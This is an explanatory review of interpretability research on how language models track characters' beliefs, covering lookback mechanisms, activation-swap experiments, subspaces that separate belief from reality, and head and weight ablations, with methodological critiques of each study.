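In one CausalToM story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The containers are opaque, and nothing in this version suggests that either character can see what the other does.

An ordering ID is a part of the activations that records whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind in the story, whatever its name. Qin Dai and colleagues described ordering IDs in 2024, in work on how models connect things with their attributes. In this story, Bob, the bottle and the beer have the ID "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee have the ID "second".

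A lookback uses two copies of the same ID. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word, next to some further information called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later word. An attention head at the later word t gives each earlier word s a weight proportional to

exp(q_t·k_s / √d), with q_t = W_Q r_t and k_s = W_K r_s,

where r is the residual stream at each word, d is the size of the vectors q and k, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. If r_t contains a pointer and r_s contains the matching address, q_t·k_s is large, so the head attends mostly to word s and copies the payload from there.

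Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers the question about Carla in these steps:

1. Attention heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". This gives "coffee" the address (second character, second container). The payload next to it is the ID "second drink".
2. In the question, the words "Carla" and "cup" pick up the IDs from their earlier mentions. The last word of the prompt collects both, which gives it the pointer (second character, second container).
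3. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the last word retrieves the payload "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a new pointer. It matches the drink's own ID at "coffee", and the last word retrieves the word "coffee" itself. This is the answer lookback.

If the question asks what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is (first character, second container). Neither address matches it, and the right answer is "unknown".

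A lookback lets two different words exchange information because they share an ID supplied by other words, whereas an induction head needs the same word to occur twice. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they read a story before any question about it. The model can label each drink as it appears and easily find it later, without working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

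### Swapping the pointer

The proposed algorithm makes an unusual prediction about the last word of the prompt. In the slides for a conference talk, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues illustrate this prediction with the following two stories.

| | Recipient story | Donor story |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
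| Second event | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee | Tea |

The researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the recipient story with those from the donor story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations there already encoded the donor's answer. When they made the same swap between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions.

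The algorithm explains this result. In the donor story, the answer is the first drink, so the swap transfers the pointer "first drink". The model then looks up the first drink in the recipient story and finds beer. If the swap had transferred the word "tea" instead, the model would have answered "tea". If it had transferred the names "Carla" and "cup", the answer would still have been "coffee", because both questions are about Carla and the cup.

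This design has a weakness, because each story contains only two drinks. Any disturbance that stopped the model from answering "coffee" but left it choosing a drink from the story would also produce "beer". Other swaps make this explanation less likely, because they act on different words and the algorithm predicts which layers each one should work at.

| Activations that the researchers swapped | What these activations hold, according to the algorithm | Change in the answer | Layers |
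|---|---|---|---|
| Names and containers, with the drink words held fixed | Ordering IDs of characters and containers | Coffee to beer | 20–34 |
| Both drink words | Address and payload for the binding lookback | Coffee to beer | 33–38 |
| Last word | Pointer for the answer lookback | Coffee to beer | 34–52 |
| Last word | The drink itself | Coffee to tea | After 56 |

For the swap at the drink words, the researchers used a donor story that described the same two events in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the donor story, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same, but "beer" now carried the IDs of the second event, so the model answered "beer" when asked about Carla, the second character.

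The algorithm also predicts when the swap at the names and containers should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose Carla's name and the cup receive the ID "first". If the drink words keep their old activations, the pointer now matches the address at "beer", so the answer should switch to "beer". If the drink words can change too, the address at "coffee" takes on the same new IDs as the pointer, so the two still match and the answer should stay "coffee". As predicted, the answer switched reliably only when the researchers held the drink words fixed, a difference that simple disruption would not explain.

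The steps also occur in order across the layers. The IDs appear at the names and containers in layers 20–34 and at the drink words in layers 33–38. The pointer "second drink" is at the last word in layers 34–52, and the model retrieves the drink between layers 52 and 56.

### When one character can see the other

In the CausalToM stories where Bob can observe Carla, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "coffee" instead of "unknown". The model must use what Carla did to answer a question about Bob.

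Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookup, the visibility lookback, to make Carla's drink available for a question about Bob. The model gives the sentence about who can observe whom its own label, a visibility ID. One copy of the label stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the observed character, in this case Carla.

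To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which one character can observe the other and inserted them into a story in which that character cannot. They then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

| Activations that the researchers swapped | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| The question and the words after it | After 31 |
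| Both | All layers after 10 |

Neither single swap works between layers 24 and 31, which Prakash and colleagues take as a sign of a lookback. Swapping only the sentence changes only the address, and swapping only the question changes only the pointer, so after either swap the two no longer match.

However, the same gap could appear without any pointer. Suppose attention heads in several layers between 24 and 31 each copy part of the visibility information directly to the question. Partway through these layers, a swap at the sentence would miss the parts already copied, and a swap at the question would miss the rest. Swapping both together can't distinguish these explanations, because it replaces nearly everything that could depend on visibility. The sentences about the drinks come earlier in the text, so information about who can see whom never reaches them.

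It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. The researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier text. Accuracy stayed low even when they blocked this attention only in the layers after the characters' ordering IDs form, so the sentence must collect something more from the earlier text. They speculate that the lookback retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, which the model would then use to find that character's drink.

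In a story with only two characters, several other payloads would have the same effect. "Carla", "the other character" and "this character knows everything in the story" would all make Bob aware of the coffee. Researchers could distinguish these payloads with a three-character story, but none of the three models that Prakash and colleagues studied could consistently solve three-character stories with visibility sentences.

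Changing a story's text provides some of the clearest evidence that models use information about visibility. In stories where Carla sees only one of two people paint a cup, Steele and colleagues switched which painter she saw. The models' answers about her belief changed in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model. When a story stated a character's belief outright, adding a clause about visibility left the answer the same in at least 95% of cases. Steele and colleagues attribute the inferred beliefs to a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues described, but they did not locate it in the network.

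### Other models and BigToM

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM, and only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without visibility sentences. Most models did worse with the visibility sentences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 95% without them and 72% with them. The untuned version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 87% without them and 43% with them, while the tuned version scored 96% and 91%, so tuning seems to help most when the model has to combine what one character did with what another could see.

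The researchers repeated their main swaps on the other two successful models, again with 80 cases per test, and concluded that both use the same mechanism. They did not search for the relevant subspaces in these models because of the computation required. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, without visibility sentences, and again found the binding and answer lookbacks. This helps address the concern about two-drink stories, since a swap that merely disrupted the model could lead it to output either of two wrong drinks.

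The researchers also tested more natural stories, from BigToM. They took the activations at the last word of a story whose answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two states in that story, and inserted them into the story about Noor and the milk. This changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk" between layers 33 and 51 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, nearly the same range as in CausalToM. After layer 59, it changed the answer to "thrilling plot" instead. Swapping activations between true-belief and false-belief versions gave a pattern like the one for visibility. The swap worked up to layer 17 at the sentence about what the character noticed, and after layer 26 at the question.

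These results are harder to interpret than those from CausalToM because the old state always comes first in BigToM. The transferred information could be "the first state", as in the algorithm, but it could also be "the old state" or "the state before the change that the character missed", since all three refer to oat milk. CausalToM avoids this ambiguity but contains no outdated beliefs, so neither set of stories shows that the model uses the order of states in the text to find a false belief.

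Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary. They also found that the answer pointer occupies substantially different subspaces in the two sets of stories. The sequence of steps may therefore generalise more widely than the directions the model uses to carry them out, and a direction found with simple stories may not work on realistic ones.

### Belief tracking or general binding

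Binding means connecting a thing with its attributes, such as a cup with the coffee in it. Models need it for many tasks that involve no beliefs. In the CausalToM stories without visibility sentences, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What does the cup contain?" A model could therefore solve most of the task with binding alone.

The model's answer depends partly on the character. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the ordering ID of the character in the question, the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink, so the model checks who is connected with which container. But it would have to make the same check to answer "What did Bob pour into the cup?", which isn't a question about belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues similarly describe the believer in this account as one part of an address, not as a marker that separates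 belief from reality. Their other experiments found a separate component that selects between belief and reality.

Research on plain facts has found nearly the same lookup. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this research commonly finds ordering information that does not depend on content. For example, a model that reads about fruit in boxes A, B and C finds the contents of box B by looking for the second fruit.

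Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this with lists of four facts, such as "Alice eats the apple", because with only two facts a swap can produce only one other answer. Zhou took the activations at the end of a question about one list and inserted them at the end of a question about a second list. If the first question was about the third fact in its list, for example, the algorithm predicts that the model will give the third fact in the second list. The table shows how often this happened when the two questions were about facts in different positions.

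| Model | Answer came from the predicted fact |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.3% |

This is essentially the swap that turned "coffee" into "beer", but with no question about belief. Zhou also found that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the activations for a question about Carol were closer to those for a second fact than to those for a third. The ordering IDs in CausalToM could also be based on facts, because each character appears in a separate event, so counting facts or names gives the same result.

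Lookup by order becomes unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models on lists of pairs such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In lists of 20, swapping the position still determined the answer at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B. In the middle, models also relied on a lookup that searches for the word in the question and another that uses a pointer tied directly to the answer word.

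A formula that combined all three kinds matched Gemma's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position reached 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming every answer is equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test and also found that it worked well at the ends of a list but much less well in the middle. A story with many characters may therefore require a different mix of lookups from a CausalToM story, where every event is at or near one end.

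The prompt may also affect which mechanism a model uses. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied stories in which someone removes objects from boxes. In Gemma models, removing an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern suggesting that the models partly use position to undo a binding. This effect mostly disappeared when the prompt included two solved examples, which suggests that examples can change how a model does the task. The CausalToM prompt has no solved examples, but it opens with six instructions about when a character forms a belief, and different instructions might lead to a different mechanism.

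The binding and answer lookbacks are therefore best understood as general retrieval methods that the model also uses for questions about beliefs. They still matter for belief tracking, because a model has to retrieve the attributed drink somehow. The visibility lookback is the part of the account most specific to beliefs, but it has the weakest evidence. A useful control would be to ask "What did Carla pour into the cup?" about the same stories and see whether the same subspaces determine the answer. Another would be to replace the visibility sentences with ordinary descriptions of people entering and leaving a room, so that the model has to infer who saw what.

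*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions about nested beliefs, using longer and more varied stories in which characters leave, eavesdrop and deceive each other. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the answer reduced the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that settle only the intermediate beliefs had much less effect. Information about each character also moved directly from that character's name to the last word, not through the other characters. Both findings fit the idea that models retrieve a belief from the story when they reach the question, but the experiments did not test whether models use ordering IDs to find it.

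## Where belief is kept apart from reality and from the model's own knowledge

The lookback experiments could not show how a model separates a false belief from the truth, because no character in the CausalToM stories has an outdated belief. In July 2026, Steele and colleagues studied this separation with stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The models also completed "The cup is", which they mostly treated as a question about reality.

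The researchers concluded that one small subspace, a value slot, holds the attributed colour regardless of who believes it. Another, a router at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes is correct or the true colour.

### Distributed alignment search

Steele and colleagues found both subspaces with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It is an interchange intervention in which training chooses the directions to swap. The researcher picks a small number of dimensions, k, and the swap is

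h_new = h_recipient + RRᵀ(h_donor − h_recipient),

where the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. As with the masks that Prakash and colleagues used, the swap leaves everything outside the chosen directions alone. Training adjusts R to make the donor's answer as likely as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The masks could only keep or drop directions from a fixed list, but this method can turn the directions to any angle.

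Geiger and colleagues show why the angle matters with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose a researcher tries to change the first input to 1 by copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1. That value is 0.60, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". Each neuron mixes the two inputs, because the network has in effect rotated them by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back before the swap, each axis holds one input and the output changes to "true".

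A subspace that passes every test can still represent less than it seems to. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved in every swap like the relation "the first word implies the second". But they could split it into separate representations of the two words, so the model had not encoded the relation. A subspace for "Noor believes this statement" might also hold only two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the milk being replaced.

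### One slot for believed and true colours

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the answer about Anna and another to change the answer about reality. They then tried each subspace on the other question and measured

transfer = (F_other − F_random) / (F_own − F_random),

where F is how often a swap changes the answer to the donor's colour. F_own is the rate on the question used for training, F_other is the rate on the other question, and F_random is the rate for a random subspace.

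| Model | Correct about belief / reality | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% / 98% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 87% |

For OLMo-2, transfer was 89% from belief to reality and 85% from reality to belief. Results were similar at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and transfer was 94% in the 14-billion-weight model when the stories described materials instead of colours. The larger model's results are better evidence because it answered well enough on all five samples of stories, while the 7-billion-weight Qwen models did so on only one.

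The researchers also compared stated beliefs with beliefs the model must infer, as when Carol sees only one of two people paint the cup. In base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief controlled the other at 74% to 97% of its own range. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% in the other direction. Inferred beliefs depended on whom Carol saw, while stated beliefs hardly did. Steele and colleagues therefore propose that both kinds of belief fill the same slot, but that the text supplies stated beliefs directly and a lookback supplies inferred ones.

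The slot may be simpler than this account suggests. The belief and reality subspaces share a core of about three dimensions. That core could just encode which colour the word names, since the stories use four colours and three dimensions are enough to tell them apart. Changing that information would be much like editing the word in the story, so it should affect any question whose answer depends on the word.

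It is also doubtful that the model writes inferred beliefs into this slot. In their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues locate the slot at the colour word. In the story about Carol, both colours come before the sentence about whom she saw, so the activations at those words can't contain her belief. A swap there would change the colour Anna used, and the model would later infer Carol's belief from the altered fact. The original paper also describes the swap as happening "at the moment of answering". If so, the slot might hold the word the model is about to produce, which would again be the same for stated and inferred beliefs.

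### A router at the question

To find the router, Steele and colleagues needed to distinguish a swap that transfers a colour from one that transfers the instruction to report a belief. They took activations from a separate donor text about a different object in a different colour. For example, someone in the donor text might believe a bowl is green, while the recipient text is the story about Anna's cup followed by "The cup is". Without a swap, the model answers "red".

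| Answer after the swap | What the swap transferred |
|---|---|
| Red | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Green | The donor's colour |
| Blue | The instruction to report the believed colour |

In all 90 test cases, the model gave the believed colour from its own story ("blue" in this example). Swaps in the opposite direction, from a donor text about reality into a question the model would otherwise answer with Anna's belief, always produced the true colour. The donor's colour never appeared. Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models all showed the same result.

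A single switch with two settings could explain these results, so the researchers tested whether the subspace that switches the model to belief could also switch it to reality, and vice versa. They counted the two subspaces as separate routers if this cross-effect was less than 0.30 times the normal effect. It was at most 0.01 in Mistral and OLMo-2. For the Qwen models, the tables show cross-effects of up to 0.20, but the text gives a maximum of 0.28. The researchers set the limit after their first Qwen results but before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, so it was a prediction only for those two families.

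A swap can also work through directions that a model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed each router from ordinary runs, without any donor, by setting that part of the activations to zero:

h_new = h − RRᵀh.

| Model | Question | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100.0% | 2.2% |
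| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

After the removal, the answers moved towards the other colour in the story, so the models could still name colours. Removing eight random directions had little effect, but this is a weak control because eight of several thousand dimensions hold very little of an activation. Removing a router from the wrong position is a stricter control, and it also had little effect. Replacing each router's activity with its average instead of zero would be a useful further test, since zero may be an unusual value.

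In one control, swapping "report the belief" into a question that already asks about a belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers in Qwen models. The swap therefore transfers something besides the choice between belief and reality. In Mistral, the result was too close to that of a random subspace to be informative.

All the router tests used stories that state the character's belief outright. They show how a model selects a stated belief over a stated fact, but not whether it uses the same router when it has to infer the belief from what the character saw.

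### What a probe finds at the colour word

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations at the two colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In layers 1 to 28, it identified with 100% accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. With shuffled labels, it performed near chance. Yet at those same words, the subspace that controlled the model's answer worked almost equally well for the question about belief and the one about reality.

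The probe shows that information distinguishing belief from reality is present at the colour word, which is unsurprising when one colour follows "believes" and the other follows "In reality". The swap shows that this information is not part of the subspace that determines which colour the model outputs. A researcher who relied on the probe might therefore conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word, while one who tried only the swap there might conclude that the model doesn't separate them at all.

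The model may still use the information in another way. To answer a question about Anna, it has to find "blue" and not "red", so something at those words probably marks which sentence each belongs to. In the lookback account, this mark would be an address and the colour would be the payload. A search for directions that change the answer to the donor's colour would find the payload but could miss the address. Researchers could test this by exchanging only the probe's information between the two words. If the model then answered "red" about Anna and "blue" about reality, it would be using that information to find the answer. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the matching pointer, but they have not tested this in the attention heads.

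Zhu and colleagues also read their probes at the last word of statements such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". That word names the value, so it is just as unclear what role the information they found plays in the model's answers.

### Paintings, the past and hypotheticals

A cup that is red in reality can be blue in a painting, in a film, in the past, or in a hypothetical situation. Gilles Fauconnier, a linguist, described these contexts, along with beliefs, as mental spaces that language builds in the same way. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats them separately because they allow different inferences. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested whether language models use one format for all of them.

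The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace to control the answer in one type of context, then applied it unchanged to the others. For example, a subspace trained on hypothetical sentences also changed answers about beliefs and about yesterday. They measured transfer on the same kind of scale as before, and decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism.

| Model | Average transfer | Range over three runs |
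|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Two of the averages only just reach the limit. Subspaces trained on paintings also transferred less well than the others. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was slightly above the average for different types of context, so belief did not stand out.

These are also the three small models that failed the selective-visibility stories, so the shared format can't be enough to work out what someone believes from what they saw. Pythia shows the strongest transfer but was at chance when it had to keep several contexts apart. High transfer may therefore partly reflect general control over which colour the model names. The test with a mismatched donor colour would help rule this out, but the researchers report it only for paintings in Qwen models, where it supported the router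 account.

The claim of one shared format also needs qualifying. When larger models processed text about a person's past and present beliefs, they used the same value slot for both, but the router that separates past from present beliefs and the router that separates belief from reality did not transfer to each other at all. This may result from how the researchers trained them. The belief-reality router might capture "not the actual world", which also applies to paintings and hypotheticals, while the past-present router has to capture a difference in time.

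Another experiment in the companion paper suggests that an intervention can change what a model reports about a fact without changing how the model uses that fact. Qwen2.5-3B was given an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour changed it every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on a second subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. By analogy, a swap that makes a model say Anna thinks the cup is blue might not change its prediction of what Anna will do.

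### Whose view the oracle label captures

In the stories about Anna and Noor, "reality" means what the text says is real, and the model's training gave it no information about the cup in Anna's story or Noor's pitcher. A probe for the oracle label could therefore be detecting either the facts of the story or what the model itself treats as true. Zhu and colleagues treat the two as the same, while van Duijn and colleagues interpret the label more cautiously, as the state of the world known to an all-knowing reader.

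The two meanings differ when a text contradicts general knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as "The capital of France is London" and told them either to use the text or to ignore it. Using a method based on distributed alignment search, they found a single direction in one layer that controlled whether the model answered "London" or "Paris". They found it in models trained for this task, but it also worked in versions without that training. The direction resembles the router, but it selects between the text and the model's knowledge. It could not by itself separate Anna's belief from the true colour of the cup, because both come from the text.

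Truth probes don't consistently follow either what an earlier sentence asserts or the model's own judgement of that sentence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using Llama-2 and OLMo models. They found that the probes responded to relevant context, but often to irrelevant context too, and that the kinds of errors depended on the layer, model and data. They also warn that a truth probe could pick up what a person in the text believes, so they left specific people out of their examples.

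True and false answers can even swap places along such a direction during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and declares itself a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect.

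If this holds for false-belief stories, a direction for real-world truth may hardly change when a model reads fiction. But the oracle probe has to follow the story because its labels come from it, so the two directions might differ. High accuracy on the oracle label would then be weak evidence of what the model itself treats as true.

When a model plays a character, it has another point of view to represent. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin. Fine-tuning on answers in character made the model adopt the role in 98% of tests. But false claims that the figures would have believed moved only 0.05 on the probes' scale, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Prompting the model to play the role also changed its answers much more than the probe readings.

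A story with three conflicting answers could show what the oracle probe detects. Suppose a novel places Paris in England and a character believes it is in Germany, while the model's own knowledge is that it is in France. A probe trained on ordinary oracle labels would be detecting the story's facts if it classified "Paris is in England" as true, and the model's knowledge if it classified "Paris is in France" as true.

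### Separate heads for facts and stated beliefs

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues studied conflicts between a person's belief and a model's knowledge. Their system, Mechanist, uses AI agents to form hypotheses about language models and run experiments. The study compares three kinds of question.

| Name | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The 2026 World Cup final is held in | New Jersey |
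| Personal belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles. In reality, the final is held in | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles. James thinks the final is held in | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" here means the model's own belief, not James's. It tests whether the model keeps to a fact it has learned after reading a conflicting opinion.

To find the attention heads that matter for each kind of question, Mechanist gave every weight θᵢ a Fisher score,

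Fᵢ = average of (∂ log P(right answer) / ∂θᵢ)²,

which is high when a small change in the weight has a large effect on the probability of the right answer. It added up the scores within each head, excluded heads that mattered strongly for world knowledge, and ablated the leading candidates by setting their output to zero.

In Pythia-1B, ablating one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86% to 34%. Ablating three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 reduced accuracy on personal beliefs from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on attributed beliefs to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and ablating random heads had little effect.

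The model had only two options, so these scores also give the percentage of cases in which it preferred the answer that James believes.

| Heads removed | Asked about reality | Asked what James thinks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% | 64 points |
| One head in layer 4 | 29% | 34% | 5 points |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 79% | 100% | 21 points |

Without the three heads, the model favoured Los Angeles far more often when asked about reality, and always when asked about James. This suggests that the heads suppress whatever the text has just asserted, which they could do without representing anyone's belief. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier work that identified particular heads as the source of the choice between copying from the text and recalling a fact.

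Removing the head in layer 4 made the model almost stop distinguishing between the two questions. It also made the answers about reality slightly worse, though they should have improved if the head simply copied answers from the text. The head may help the model recognise that the question is about James. But the attributed-belief question repeats his name and the text mentions only one possible answer, so a head that copies from the sentence about James would be enough to produce this result. Asking where the final takes place in a novel James wrote would help test whether the head has anything to do with belief.

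Wang and colleagues also improved the models' answers by using a probe to identify the kind of question and then amplifying the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, compared with at most 3.1 points from a hint in the prompt. But the largest gain is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because Pythia-410M was the only one of the three models in which the study could not clearly locate the heads. The probe could also have identified the kind of question from phrases such as "In reality".

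The study also found heads for attributed beliefs in OLMo and Qwen models, though the larger models depended on many more heads to keep to a known fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such labels. It describes research by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the text and heads that favoured stored knowledge could swap roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

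Pythia's saved training checkpoints show that the 1-billion-weight model was already good at reporting attributed beliefs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but learned to keep to known facts later and more gradually. As each ability improved, removing the corresponding heads did more damage. Wang and colleagues interpret this as separate mechanisms forming for the two kinds of belief. The order of learning also fits the simpler explanation, because a model can copy "Los Angeles" from the text before it has learned where the final takes place.

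## Searching for neurons and parameters that belief reasoning depends on

Wang and colleagues used Fisher scores to find whole attention heads that help a model report a stated belief. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, had already used such scores to select individual weights, and reported that changing as few as 0.001% of a model's weights clearly worsened its answers to belief questions. Other researchers have used a method from brain imaging to look for groups of units that respond to stories about beliefs. Both kinds of study damage the selected parts and retest the model, but it is difficult to show that the damage affects reasoning about beliefs in particular.

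### Ranking weights by their effect on belief questions

Wu and colleagues wrote stories with the same structure as Kosinski's test. In one, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise, and his wife Linda moves them to a cabinet. The researchers then estimated how strongly the model's loss on the final word depends on each weight. If every weight θᵢ changes by a small amount Δθᵢ, the loss rises by approximately

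ΔL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (Δθᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher score, the average squared slope of the loss over the stories. The approximation treats each weight separately. It also assumes that training has already brought the average slope of the loss close to zero, which is doubtful here because the models trained on ordinary text and not on these stories.

In each weight matrix, the researchers selected the fraction κ of weights with the highest Fᵢ. Overwriting all of these also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. They therefore repeated the calculation on a large collection of web text and spared any weight that appeared in both selections:

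mask = m_belief × (1 − m_text),

where each m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for the rest. Finally, they replaced every weight in the mask with the average of the other weights in its matrix.

For Llama-3-8B, κ was 0.003%, so the procedure changed at most about 210,000 of the model's 8 billion weights. Average accuracy over eight kinds of question fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.1 to 7.5. This is an increase of more than 20%, though Wu and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as marginal. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on either measure.

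### Whether the damage is specific to beliefs

Random weights are a weak control because most individual weights have little effect on any task. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that certain individual weights are critical to the general performance of two OLMo models, although zeroing the largest weights in some other models did no harm. A small set of weights can therefore have a large effect without having anything to do with beliefs. A stricter control would use the weights that score highest for a different question about the same stories, such as where the keys really are.

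The comparison with web text may also have excluded too few weights. Wu and colleagues measured the loss on web text at every word, and a model can predict many words from the few before them. On the belief stories, they measured the loss only at the final word, which depends on sentences much further back. So weights that help a model use distant sentences, whatever the topic, could easily rank high for the stories and low for the web text.

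The reported drops are also larger than a fair test would give, because the researchers tried 25 values of κ for each model and reported the one with the lowest belief score. The models' answers involved some randomness, so the lowest of 25 scores is partly due to chance.

Two of the eight kinds of question concern false beliefs, and the other six are true-belief controls. Across the study's 14 ordinary transformers, the average drop in accuracy was 9 points on false beliefs and 13 on the controls, and the drop was larger on the controls in nine of the 14. Llama-3-8B showed a drop that looks specific to false beliefs, with average accuracy falling by 31 points on those questions and by 7 on the controls. Some models answered few false-belief questions correctly to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall, but a set of weights dedicated to false beliefs should still have produced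 a larger average drop on those questions than on the controls.

Accuracy on false beliefs rose in some models. The table shows three models' results on stories like the one about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the controls, the label is correct, a friend tells Sam what is inside, or Sam opens the bag and looks.

| Model | False belief | Correct label | Friend tells Sam | Sam looks inside |
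|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66 → 32 | 83.5 → 82.5 | 94.5 → 81.5 | 42 → 50 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 74 → 63.5 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 41 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 47 → 56 | 77 → 40 | 58 → 45.5 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at false beliefs and worse at all three controls. A stronger tendency to name whatever is not in the bag would produce all four changes. A stronger tendency to repeat the label would likewise produce the changes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's average over all eight question types fell only from 38.3% to 38.1%, even though the researchers had chosen the mask for the largest drop.

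Wu and colleagues found that the change also made most models worse at repeating passages of up to 100 tokens, especially long ones. Their measure counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the output, so it would miss errors in word order. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, also fell in most models. They fell most on questions about moral scenarios and logical fallacies, which the researchers take as a sign of a link to social reasoning. But a model that has trouble using its input would also do badly on questions that require careful reading.

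### The link to positional encoding

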